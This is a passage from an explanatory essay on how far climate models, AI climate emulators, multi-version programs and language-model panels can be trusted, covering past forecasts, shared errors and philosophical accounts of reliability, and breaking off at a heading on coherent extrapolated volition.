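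The corrected version simulated twentieth-century warming well, but the faulty one had also simulated it reasonably well, so comparing the model with recent temperatures had not revealed the problem. CESM's consistency test couldn't reveal it either, because the accepted version contained the fault.

Past climates have drawbacks as tests of climate models. Scientists infer ice-age temperatures from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of shells on the seabed, and can easily be wrong by a degree. Once modelers have used ice-age data to correct a model, those data are no longer an independent test of the corrected model.

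### Three early forecasts

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how temperature would change with height in a single column of air that represented the whole planet. When they doubled carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million, the surface warmed by about 2.4°C. Much of this warming came from water vapor, a greenhouse gas that increases as air warms. With the amount of vapor held fixed, the surface warmed by only 1.3°C.

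Carbon dioxide has since risen from about 322 to about 425 parts per million. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so this rise is log₂(425/322) ≈ 0.4 of a doubling, and the 1967 result implies about 0.4 × 2.4 ≈ 1°C of warming. The world has warmed by about 1.1°C. Such a close match is partly luck, because the calculation left out both the ocean, which has delayed the warming, and the other greenhouse gases, which have added to it.

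Manabe and Wetherald also found that the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometers up, would cool. Carbon dioxide there mostly helps the air radiate heat to space. Satellites have measured a cooling of roughly half a degree per decade in the middle and upper stratosphere since 1979. Ozone loss caused some of this cooling. But a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere, so the cooling is good evidence that the sun is not causing the warming below.

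The third forecast followed the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which left reflective particles in the stratosphere. In January 1992 James Hansen's group at NASA published a forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree by late that year and then recover, which is roughly what happened. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues used the eruption to test the role of water vapor and found that a model with the vapor's response switched off cooled too little. But the cooling lasted only a few years, so we can learn little from it about slow processes such as the uptake of heat by the deep ocean.

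### Seventeen old projections

People tend to remember forecasts that came true, so a systematic survey is better evidence than a few famous successes. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues looked for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a series of future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, the earliest from 1970. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They also examined the fourth report, from 2007, but left it out of the main count because ten years of data were too few.

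The group compared each projection with measurements taken between its publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

A projection can fail this test because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly, even if the model responds correctly to whatever emissions it is given. The group therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as

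implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF.

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the increase in forcing from human activities, and 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. By this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The increase from ten to 14 is less impressive than it sounds because the second test is easier to pass. Its margins of error are wider because past forcing is uncertain, mostly due to aerosols. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average, including the 2007 projection, was 0.69 on both tests.

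Some early projections succeeded because their errors canceled. Many models from the 1970s ignored the ocean and had the air adjust to new forcing at once, which made warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which slowed the warming too much. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scores 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 after accounting for forcing.

Still, these models predicted warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so nobody could have obtained the forecast by extending a recent trend. Projections from the 1990s were a weaker test of the models, because by then a straight line through the previous twenty years would also have done quite well.

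### Separating bad emissions from a bad response

Hansen's 1988 projections are the best known of the set, partly because he presented them to Congress. He ran one model with three assumptions about greenhouse gases. Scenario A had rapid growth, B was the one he thought most plausible, and C had drastic cuts. The trends below are from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* and run from 1984 to its January 2026 update. The skill scores cover 1988 to 2017.

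| | Warming per decade | Skill for temperature | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.35°C | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | 0.29°C | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | 0.15°C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Observed | 0.23°C | | |

Scenario C has the best score for temperature, although it assumed emissions cuts that never happened. The model was rather too sensitive to greenhouse gases, and the scenario's low emissions offset that error.

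For Scenario B, Hausfather and colleagues found that the projected warming from 1988 to 2017 was about 54 percent too large, while the forcing grew 27 percent too fast. If warming is proportional to forcing, the two errors multiply:

1.54 = 1.27 × 1.21.

With the right forcing, the model would have warmed about 21 percent too much instead of 54 percent. Model trends also use air temperature everywhere, whereas observed trends use water temperature at sea, which rises a little more slowly. Reducing the model's trend by about 7 percent to correct for this leaves an excess of about 13 percent (1.21 × 0.93 ≈ 1.13). That is within the uncertainty, but Hansen's model would also be expected to warm too much, because it would eventually warm by 4.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled, while the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C.

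Most of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, industrial gases that governments later restricted to protect the ozone layer. The correction uses estimates of what happened to the gases and leaves the model's response as Hansen published it. Changing assumptions afterwards can make a failed forecast look accurate, but this correction couldn't have done that for a model whose response was badly wrong, and it made Scenario C look worse.

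### What the models got wrong

Global temperature is an average, and errors in different places can cancel in it. More detailed tests have gone less well.

Predicted trends in Arctic sea ice went from "much too stable to about right" over several generations of models, according to RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons*. By the time the predictions were about right, the ice had visibly shrunk, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct early forecast would have been. In the Antarctic, most models showed sea ice declining from 1979, but the real ice expanded slightly until about 2014 and then shrank abruptly.

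Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that models simulate a warming of the tropical Pacific that resembles El Niño, with the eastern Pacific warming most, but the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled in recent decades. This mismatch matters far beyond the Pacific because the pattern of sea temperatures affects clouds and how easily the planet loses heat.

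Models also simulate moisture poorly in dry regions. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared trends from 1981 to 2014 and found that conventional models miss the drying of the air over the American Southwest. These models were given the observed sea temperatures, so errors in simulating the ocean can't fully explain the failure. The models also overestimated the trend in extreme heat in the Midwest and the warming of the upper air over the tropics.

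Rainfall is harder to judge because the observations are poor too. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) found in *AIMIP Phase 1* that a conventional model from the laboratory in Princeton didn't fully reproduce an intensifying band of rain over the central Pacific. But they compared the model with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a forecasting model, and ERA5's rainfall trends don't fully agree with observations. A mismatch like this could come from an error in either the climate model or ERA5.

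Some of the errors are toward too little warming. Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it loses, rose from an average of 0.79 watts per square meter in 2006–18 to 1.12 in 2013–25, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues found that the imbalance is now almost double what models predicted, the magazine Eos reports, possibly because the models misrepresent aerosols or the pattern of sea temperatures.

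### The models that warm too fast

Scientists compare climate models by their transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1 percent a year for about 70 years. Models in CMIP6, the international comparison that began around 2019, have responses ranging from 1.3 to 3.0°C. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these models have a response above 2.4°C, the top of the IPCC's very likely range in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021.

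Earlier IPCC reports based their global temperature projections largely on the average and spread of the models. For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC combined the models with observed warming and with a separate estimate of the climate's sensitivity, which drew on observations, past climates and the physics of individual processes. This reduced the influence of the models that warm fastest. RealClimate uses a simpler method, dropping every model whose transient response is outside 1.4 to 2.2°C. It reports that the sea temperatures in the remaining models "line up nicely" with observations, but some of that agreement results from the selection, because the range is partly based on observed warming.

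Researchers now disagree about whether the fast models should have been treated this way. The usual argument relies on a pattern among models, called an emergent constraint. Suppose models that warmed by 0.15°C per decade in the past have a transient response of 1.5°C, and models that warmed by 0.25°C have 2.5°C. If the real world warmed by 0.19°C per decade, a line through the models gives a response of 1.9°C. Boardman and colleagues fitted such a line to 31 models, using the warming between 1975–85 and 2014–24, and estimated a response of 1.81°C, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Including the record years 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly.

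Gyuleva and colleagues think estimates of this kind are too low because natural fluctuations hid some of the warming. If the fluctuations hid 0.02°C per decade in the example, the trend caused by people would be 0.21°C and the estimate would rise to 2.1°C. They used a statistical method to remove these fluctuations. They then tested the models against satellite measurements of absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat from 2001 to 2024, and got a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C.

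Aris (2026) collected reactions from other scientists in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but is not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good benchmark. Gyuleva said the results need confirmation from other sources.

The two ranges overlap between 1.9 and about 2.3°C, and much of the disagreement is about the Pacific. If the cool eastern Pacific was a passing fluctuation, Gyuleva and colleagues are right to filter it out. If the models simulate the Pacific wrongly, they share an error that fitting a line through their results can't correct, and both estimates are in doubt. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reposts an analysis by Hausfather in which older models better match the warming since 1970 and the newest better match the last two decades. He thinks it is too early to tell which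 will prove right.

### The Department of Energy report of 2025

These errors became a political issue when the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked five authors for a report on climate science. In *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) set out to present evidence that challenges the mainstream view. They had about two months to write a draft.

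They argue that climate models offer "little guidance" on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, because the CMIP6 models' estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide range from 1.8 to 5.7°C. They add that most models have simulated too much warming since 1979, at the surface and especially higher in the atmosphere, and that models with low sensitivity fit the surface record best. They conclude that projections of future warming are exaggerated.

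More than 85 scientists replied to the DOE report within a month, in over 400 pages. In *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp summarize the scientists' case that the report's five authors chose evidence selectively. For example, the report emphasizes that models overestimate warming in the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1 percent of the planet and where changes in land use and natural variation have offset much of the warming. The scientists found that, across the Northern Hemisphere, models are as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it. They also found that nearly 11 percent of the report's citations are to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4 percent in the IPCC's report on the physical science.

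In a separate factcheck with dozens of scientists, Carbon Brief counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the report. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) complained of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and their professional societies. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. criticized both sides and, in *Science is Not Team Sport*, called the two documents together an example of how not to assess science.

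The five authors are right that many models warm too fast and that the upper air over the tropics is a persistent problem, which Rucker and colleagues found independently. But this doesn't show that official projections are exaggerated, because the IPCC had already discounted the fast models. The five authors acknowledge in their report that the IPCC did not rely on climate simulations to assess sensitivity. Their preference for low sensitivity also conflicts with the satellite data. CICERO's *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes a comparison of these data with 37 models, in which the models with low sensitivity had more trouble reproducing the measured changes in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat.

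The courts considered the group's procedure and did not rule on its science. The department disbanded the group, and on January 30, 2026, a federal judge declared that it had been subject to the law on advisory committees. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had objected to the group's secrecy. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court was satisfied that the government had since repaired the harm by disclosing the group's records.

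The Environmental Protection Agency had cited a draft of the report when it proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for regulating them. It revoked the finding in February 2026. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion by states and environmental groups saying that the agency's final rule "purported to eschew reliance" on the report. In September, Earthjustice described its challenge to the revocation in *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026).

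### AI models outside their training range

A new kind of climate model learns at least part of the atmosphere's behavior from data. Some, called emulators, replace the whole atmospheric model with a neural network. Others are hybrids that keep the equations for large-scale winds and learn the rest. They need little computing power to run, but they have far more freedom to fit past data during training than a conventional model has during tuning.

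Henn and colleagues organized a joint test of eight such models from six groups. Each group trained its AI components only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and each model then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Most had smaller errors in average climate than the Princeton model. That comparison favors the AI models, because they were trained on the same data set used to measure the errors and the Princeton model was not. From 2015 to 2024, the decade outside the training data, some models reproduced the faster warming and others clearly underestimated it.

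The harder test was to warm every sea by 2 or 4°C. In conventional models, land then warms more than the ocean.

| Model | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Land warms more than the ocean, much as in the Princeton model |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Widespread warming, with no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

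The eighth entry was a coarser version of NeuralGCM. Nobody has observed a world with seas 4°C warmer, so the standard for comparison is a set of conventional models. Even so, three models that reproduced much of the past climate well showed land cooling when every sea warmed, which is wrong by any physical reasoning.

A model can fit its training data and still predict wrongly under new conditions if two influences always changed together in that data. For example, if every one-unit rise in carbon dioxide came with 1°C of sea warming and 1.5°C of land warming, a model could learn that land warming is 1.5 times sea warming and that carbon dioxide has no separate effect. It could also learn that land warming is twice the rise in carbon dioxide minus half the sea warming, since 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both rules fit the past data perfectly. But if the seas warm by 4°C while carbon dioxide stays the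 same, the first rule predicts that the land will warm by 6°C, and the second predicts that it will cool by 2°C.

Researchers are still trying to separate these influences. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) attributes unphysical behavior in earlier versions of the emulator ACE to this kind of correlation in their training data. Such a correlation can't explain the cooling in the joint test, because Henn and colleagues didn't give the models carbon dioxide as an input. They had worried that a model would use the gas's steady rise to identify dates and memorize when each El Niño occurred. They suspect that network design and sensitivity to large-scale changes in the input contribute to the cooling, but they have not found the cause.

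Training on a wider range of climates helps. Researchers trained another version of ACE on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and it reproduced a simulation with three times the present level. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes this as interpolation, since three lies between two and four. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) proposes testing ocean emulators on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, which is new to them but not far outside the conditions in their training data.

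Rucker and colleagues found that two AI models, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, reproduce the warming of the upper air over the tropics, which conventional models have long struggled to do. But both underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the Southwest, and neither captured the drying there. Their successes are also weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be, because NeuralGCM's training data covered the whole period of the comparison and ACE2's covered more than half of it.

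### Validated for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. Because the results are so mixed, it makes little sense to ask whether climate models in general have passed. A street map that doesn't show hills is fine for finding an address but useless for planning a wheelchair route, however many addresses it gets right. A test supports using a model for some purpose only if there is reason to expect that a model unfit for that purpose would fail the test.

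On this view, the record of past projections is good evidence that models can estimate global warming over a few decades. It is poor evidence for their projections of regional rainfall, since a model could get the global temperature right and the rain wrong. Even a model that warms too fast may be useful. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Hausfather and four other scientists recommended using such models to estimate what the world would be like at 2°C of warming instead of in 2050, because the estimate for 2°C doesn't depend on how quickly the model gets there.

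Parker's approach still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which tests are relevant to which purpose. This is hardest when the purpose is to project a climate that nobody has measured. In the last section's formula, warming is F/(κ − λ). In one model, κ − λ might always be 2, while in another it might start at 2.1 and fall by 0.1 for each degree of warming, perhaps because clouds thin out.

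| Forcing | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50°C | 0.49°C |
| 2 | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| 6 | 3.0°C | 3.4°C |

Up to a forcing of 2, the two models differ by only about a hundredth of a degree, which no thermometer record could detect because natural variation from year to year is far larger. But at a forcing of 6 they differ by 0.4°C. A formula for idealized reflection would have the same problem if people could check it only against the brief reflection they have time for.

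Conventional models have some protection against this because energy and momentum will still be conserved in a warmer world, but the cloud formulas might not hold. Scientists can test them against past warm periods, such as one about three million years ago when Earth was 1 to 3°C warmer than today, although the temperatures and carbon dioxide levels of that time are known much less precisely than those of the last century.

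## Agreement between models and the track record of a method

When nobody can measure the climate that a model projects, scientists often check whether other models project the same thing. They can also point to a method's past successes. Both are evidence, but people easily overestimate how strong that evidence is.

### Shared errors

Suppose three methods answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely, all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1 percent of questions and right on 0.9³ = 72.9 percent. When all three agree, their answer is therefore wrong about once in 730 times.

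Now suppose all three methods rely on the same textbook, and its mistakes make all of them wrong on 5 percent of questions. On the rest, each errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, so each method is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. All three are wrong on about 5 percent of questions and right on about 81 percent, so about one in 17 unanimous answers is wrong.

| Methods that all agree | Chance they are wrong, independent errors | Chance they are wrong, shared textbook |
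|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 8.3% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 92% |

The last column eventually rises because the methods always agree when the textbook is wrong, but a hundred methods seldom all agree when it is right, since at least one usually makes a mistake of its own. A majority vote avoids this problem, but its error rate never falls below 5 percent, however many methods vote.

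Independent errors can coincide, as when two Lean checkers with unrelated bugs accepted the same invalid disproof, but this rarely happens by accident. People who see only the methods' answers can't easily tell how often the methods fail together, because they need correct answers from another source for comparison.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by having different people each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and takes the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

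Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

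Four programs compared angles by comparing their cosines. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near 0°. The cosines of 1° and 2° differ by less than 0.0005, so a program that compares numbers with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. Other students had to test whether three points lie on a line. They remembered that the angle at one of the points can be 0° but forgot that it can also be 180°.

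Knight and Leveson thought the programs might share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates is not a good explanation. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

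Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem and fairly short programs. When supporters of N-version programming attacked it, they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Voting can still be useful despite their result, but a calculation that assumes independence will overestimate its reliability.

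*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the first tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

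Voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Discarding that program would have reduced the average for single programs to about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, apparently because at least two of their three programs contained the circle mistake.

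Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

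In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the models was right. Weaker models lowered the vote's score, but they would have done much less harm if their errors had been independent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. If a panel of AI models agreed on a verdict about values, the size of the panel would therefore be little evidence that the verdict was right.

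### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate modelers usually develop a new model from their previous one, and they also borrow code from other groups. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were, and the groups reflected many of these shared origins. Models from the same institution strongly resembled each other, as did models that used versions of the same atmosphere program.

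*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examined the next generation of models. The newer models matched observations better, but most still had strong ties to their predecessors. The paper says this dependence complicates the interpretation of groups of models but "largely goes unnoticed".

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a group is worth. They took 24 models and mapped where each one differed from observations, for 35 quantities such as rainfall and cloud cover. If two models are too wet and too dry in the same places, their error maps have a correlation near 1, and the second model adds little information. One of their two measures is equivalent to

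effective number = M² / (sum of r²),

where M is the number of models and r is the correlation between two error maps. The sum covers every pairing of one model with another, counted in both orders, and also each model with itself. If the 24 maps are unrelated, only the 24 self-pairings count, and the result is 576/24 = 24. If all the maps are identical, it is 576/576 = 1. If every two different models have a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 24 + 552 × 0.25 = 162, so the 24 models count as only 576/162 ≈ 3.6. No number of additional models with the same correlation could raise this above 4.

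The result depends on how one treats the errors that all the models share. Pennell and Reichler found that the 24 models count as about 7.5 to 9 after subtracting the shared errors. With those errors left in, the measure above gave three or four. The larger number is useful for judging how much the models differ, but the smaller one is more relevant to whether their agreement is evidence, because agreement can't reveal an error that every model shares. Both numbers are only rough guides, since some of the shared error may be in the observations, and models that make similar errors about today's climate may still make different ones about future warming.

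Climate scientists now often weight models instead of counting each one equally. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) proposed one such scheme. In a common later version, a model gets more weight if it matches observations well and less if the group contains near-copies of it. Suppose two nearly identical models project 4°C of warming, an unrelated one projects 2.5°C, and all three match observations equally well. The plain average is 3.5°C. If the two near-copies together count as one model, the average falls to 3.25°C.

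In 2020 Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied a scheme of this kind to the CMIP6 models. It lowered the average warming projected by the end of the century under very high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C, because some of the fastest-warming models had matched past observations poorly.

Giving more weight to models that performed well in the past is more debatable than discounting copies. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the whole group. They studied an older generation of models, but their result is a reason not to favor the best performers too heavily.

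### Whether agreement confirms a result

Philosophers call a result robust if models with different assumptions all produce it. In Michael Weisberg's account, as Durán and Formanek describe it, researchers first find a result that varied models share and then look for the common structure that produces it. For example, climate models with different grids and cloud formulas all predict warming when carbon dioxide rises, and in all of them the gas absorbs heat radiation. Researchers can then conclude that if the real world has that structure, it should also warm, other things being equal.

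Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement among climate models does not by itself justify much more confidence in an interesting prediction about the future climate. Agreement would make a prediction more likely to be true if scientists had reason to think that at least one of the models was probably right about it, or that the models covered the plausible possibilities well. Parker doubted that scientists could show either for the available models, which come from whichever centers choose to take part.

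Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, thinks the models that produce a robust result can confirm it. In her view, besides the agreement between models, scientists have separate evidence for the core the models share and for many of the assumptions that differ between them, and each model has matched several kinds of observations. When the result holds across all these differences, scientists have better reason to accept the core.

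Much of the disagreement between Parker and Lloyd arises because they consider different evidence. Parker asks what agreement between models adds, while Lloyd also counts the support for the models' parts. Lloyd's case is strong for basic warming, since physicists have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation. It is much weaker for the pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific, where the models may share an error. Agreement is good evidence that a result doesn't come from the assumptions on which the models differ, but it can't rule out an error they have in common.

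### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Formanek argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. People don't need to follow the simulation's steps. This view, called computational reliabilism, is adapted from Alvin Goldman's theory that reliable processes, such as good eyesight in daylight, justify the beliefs they produce.

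Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods that support a simulation. They name four such sources of trust:

- code verification and validation
- robustness across different models
- a history of successful and failed uses
- expert judgment

They consider verification and validation stronger than expert judgment, which can be idiosyncratic. They admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

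Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other followed travel between whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second showed 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. Durán and Formanek think this agreement gives researchers good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake there could have made both wrong in the same way.

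The four sources of trust aren't independent either. Experts choose the tests, decide whether models differ enough, and build up the history of successes. If the experts in a field share a mistaken belief, it could weaken all four at once.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that validation doesn't solve the problem of opacity as Durán and Formanek define it. The problem they describe is that nobody can check whether the output follows from the model's assumptions, while validation compares the output with the world. The objection is correct, but it weakens their theory only a little. If a model has repeatedly matched observations, people can have good reason to trust it for similar cases even if they can't check how it produced its output.

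*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. The indicators of reliability now cover technical performance, the algorithm's connection with established science, and debate in the scientific community. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to distinguish criminals from other people, and reported about 95 percent accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 percent. They took this as evidence that the network had not merely fitted noise.

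Durán replies that accuracy alone doesn't justify calling someone a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. The random labels suggest that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos, but they don't resolve Durán's objection, because that difference may have had nothing to do with crime.

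### Reliable for which questions?

How often a process is right depends on which class of problems we consider. The earlier averaging program, for example, fails when the sum of its two numbers exceeds 2,147,483,647, so its reliability depends on how often its inputs add up to more than that.

| Whole numbers to average | How often the program is right |
|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 billion | Always |
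| Both from 0 to 2,147,483,647 | About half the time |
| Both from 1.1 billion to 2,147,483,647 | Never |

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Durán requires reliability over "an appropriate range of cases" and accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment.

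That restriction is sensible, but people need to know the range before the failures happen. For the averaging program, they can work out the range from how the computer stores numbers. This is a difficulty for a theory that tries to justify results without looking inside the algorithm, because a good record doesn't show where it stops applying.

A method's track record is harder to rely on when the question is of a new kind. If a method answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on such questions is probably below 1 percent, because a method with a 1 percent error rate would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent chance of doing so well. But this calculation applies only to the kind of question sampled, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another.

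Even for familiar questions, a track record can't support claims of extreme reliability. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when software has to be that reliable.

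Some track records carry over to new questions. A proof checker applies the same rules to a theorem about prime numbers as to one about maps, so its past performance is relevant to both. Climate models' successful forecasts carry over less well to a much warmer world. A computed value has no relevant record behind it, because nobody has ever observed the outcome of idealized reflection. A program could have solved thousands of other problems without one confirmed success at this one.

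### What an assessment adds

Most people who need to know about climate change can't judge a model's code, the earlier models it was built from, or its past performance. They could count how many experts agree, but experts can share errors, as models do. Goldman pointed out in 2001 that if followers accept whatever their leader says, their agreement adds no evidence that the leader is right.

The IPCC gives these people an assessment of the evidence but doesn't run its own climate models. For the physical science part of its Sixth Assessment Report, 234 authors reviewed more than 14,000 papers and dealt with over 78,000 review comments. They used fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Governments approve the summary line by line, but its wording must be consistent with the scientists' full report.

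The IPCC's 2013 report shows what expert judgment can add. For each emissions path, the report took its range of warming from the middle 90 percent of the models' results. If the models were a fair sample of the possibilities, that range would have been "very likely". The report called it only "likely", to allow for uncertainty that the differences between models didn't capture. Readers could not have worked out the size of that allowance from a graph of the models' results alone.

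Assessments can also go wrong. The IPCC's 2007 report said, without sound evidence, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the IPCC admitted the mistake, and a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organization of science academies, found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the reviewers' comments on the passage. The IPCC then changed its procedures, including those for handling review comments and correcting errors. People who can't judge a climate model can still check whether critics could object, whether the authors answered them, and whether the institution corrects its mistakes.

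## Stating and deriving a computed value formally

Nobody has ever confirmed a computed value, so trusting one would require looking closely at its specification and at how a program derived a verdict from it. Proof assistants are very good at checking the derivation. Researchers' attempts to define idealized reflection exactly and to derive moral conclusions by machine give some idea of how far formal methods can go.

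### Two things a verdict could report

Suppose a computation's verdict is that a town should build a new clinic. This could mean that residents would endorse the clinic after a stated process of reflection, or that building it is right regardless of what they would think.

On the first reading, the verdict is a claim about people, and the specification defines what would make it true. Someone checking it would look for mistakes in the description of the residents and in the calculation. A shocking verdict would not by itself be evidence of a mistake. If the residents would still want to keep a cruel custom after all the specified reflection, "keep it" is the correct output.

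On the second reading, reflection is an instrument for finding moral truth, as a thermometer is for measuring temperature. Even a perfect calculation of what the residents would endorse could then give the wrong answer, so we would need a separate reason to think that reflection leads people toward moral truth. We can test a thermometer in melting ice because we already know the ice's temperature. The closest moral equivalent is to test reflection against judgments people already feel sure of, but that test isn't independent, because the reflection starts from those same judgments.

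Some philosophers hold that moral truth is whatever people would accept after the right kind of reflection. On this view the two readings agree, but only if the specification describes that kind of reflection, and somebody has to defend the choice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

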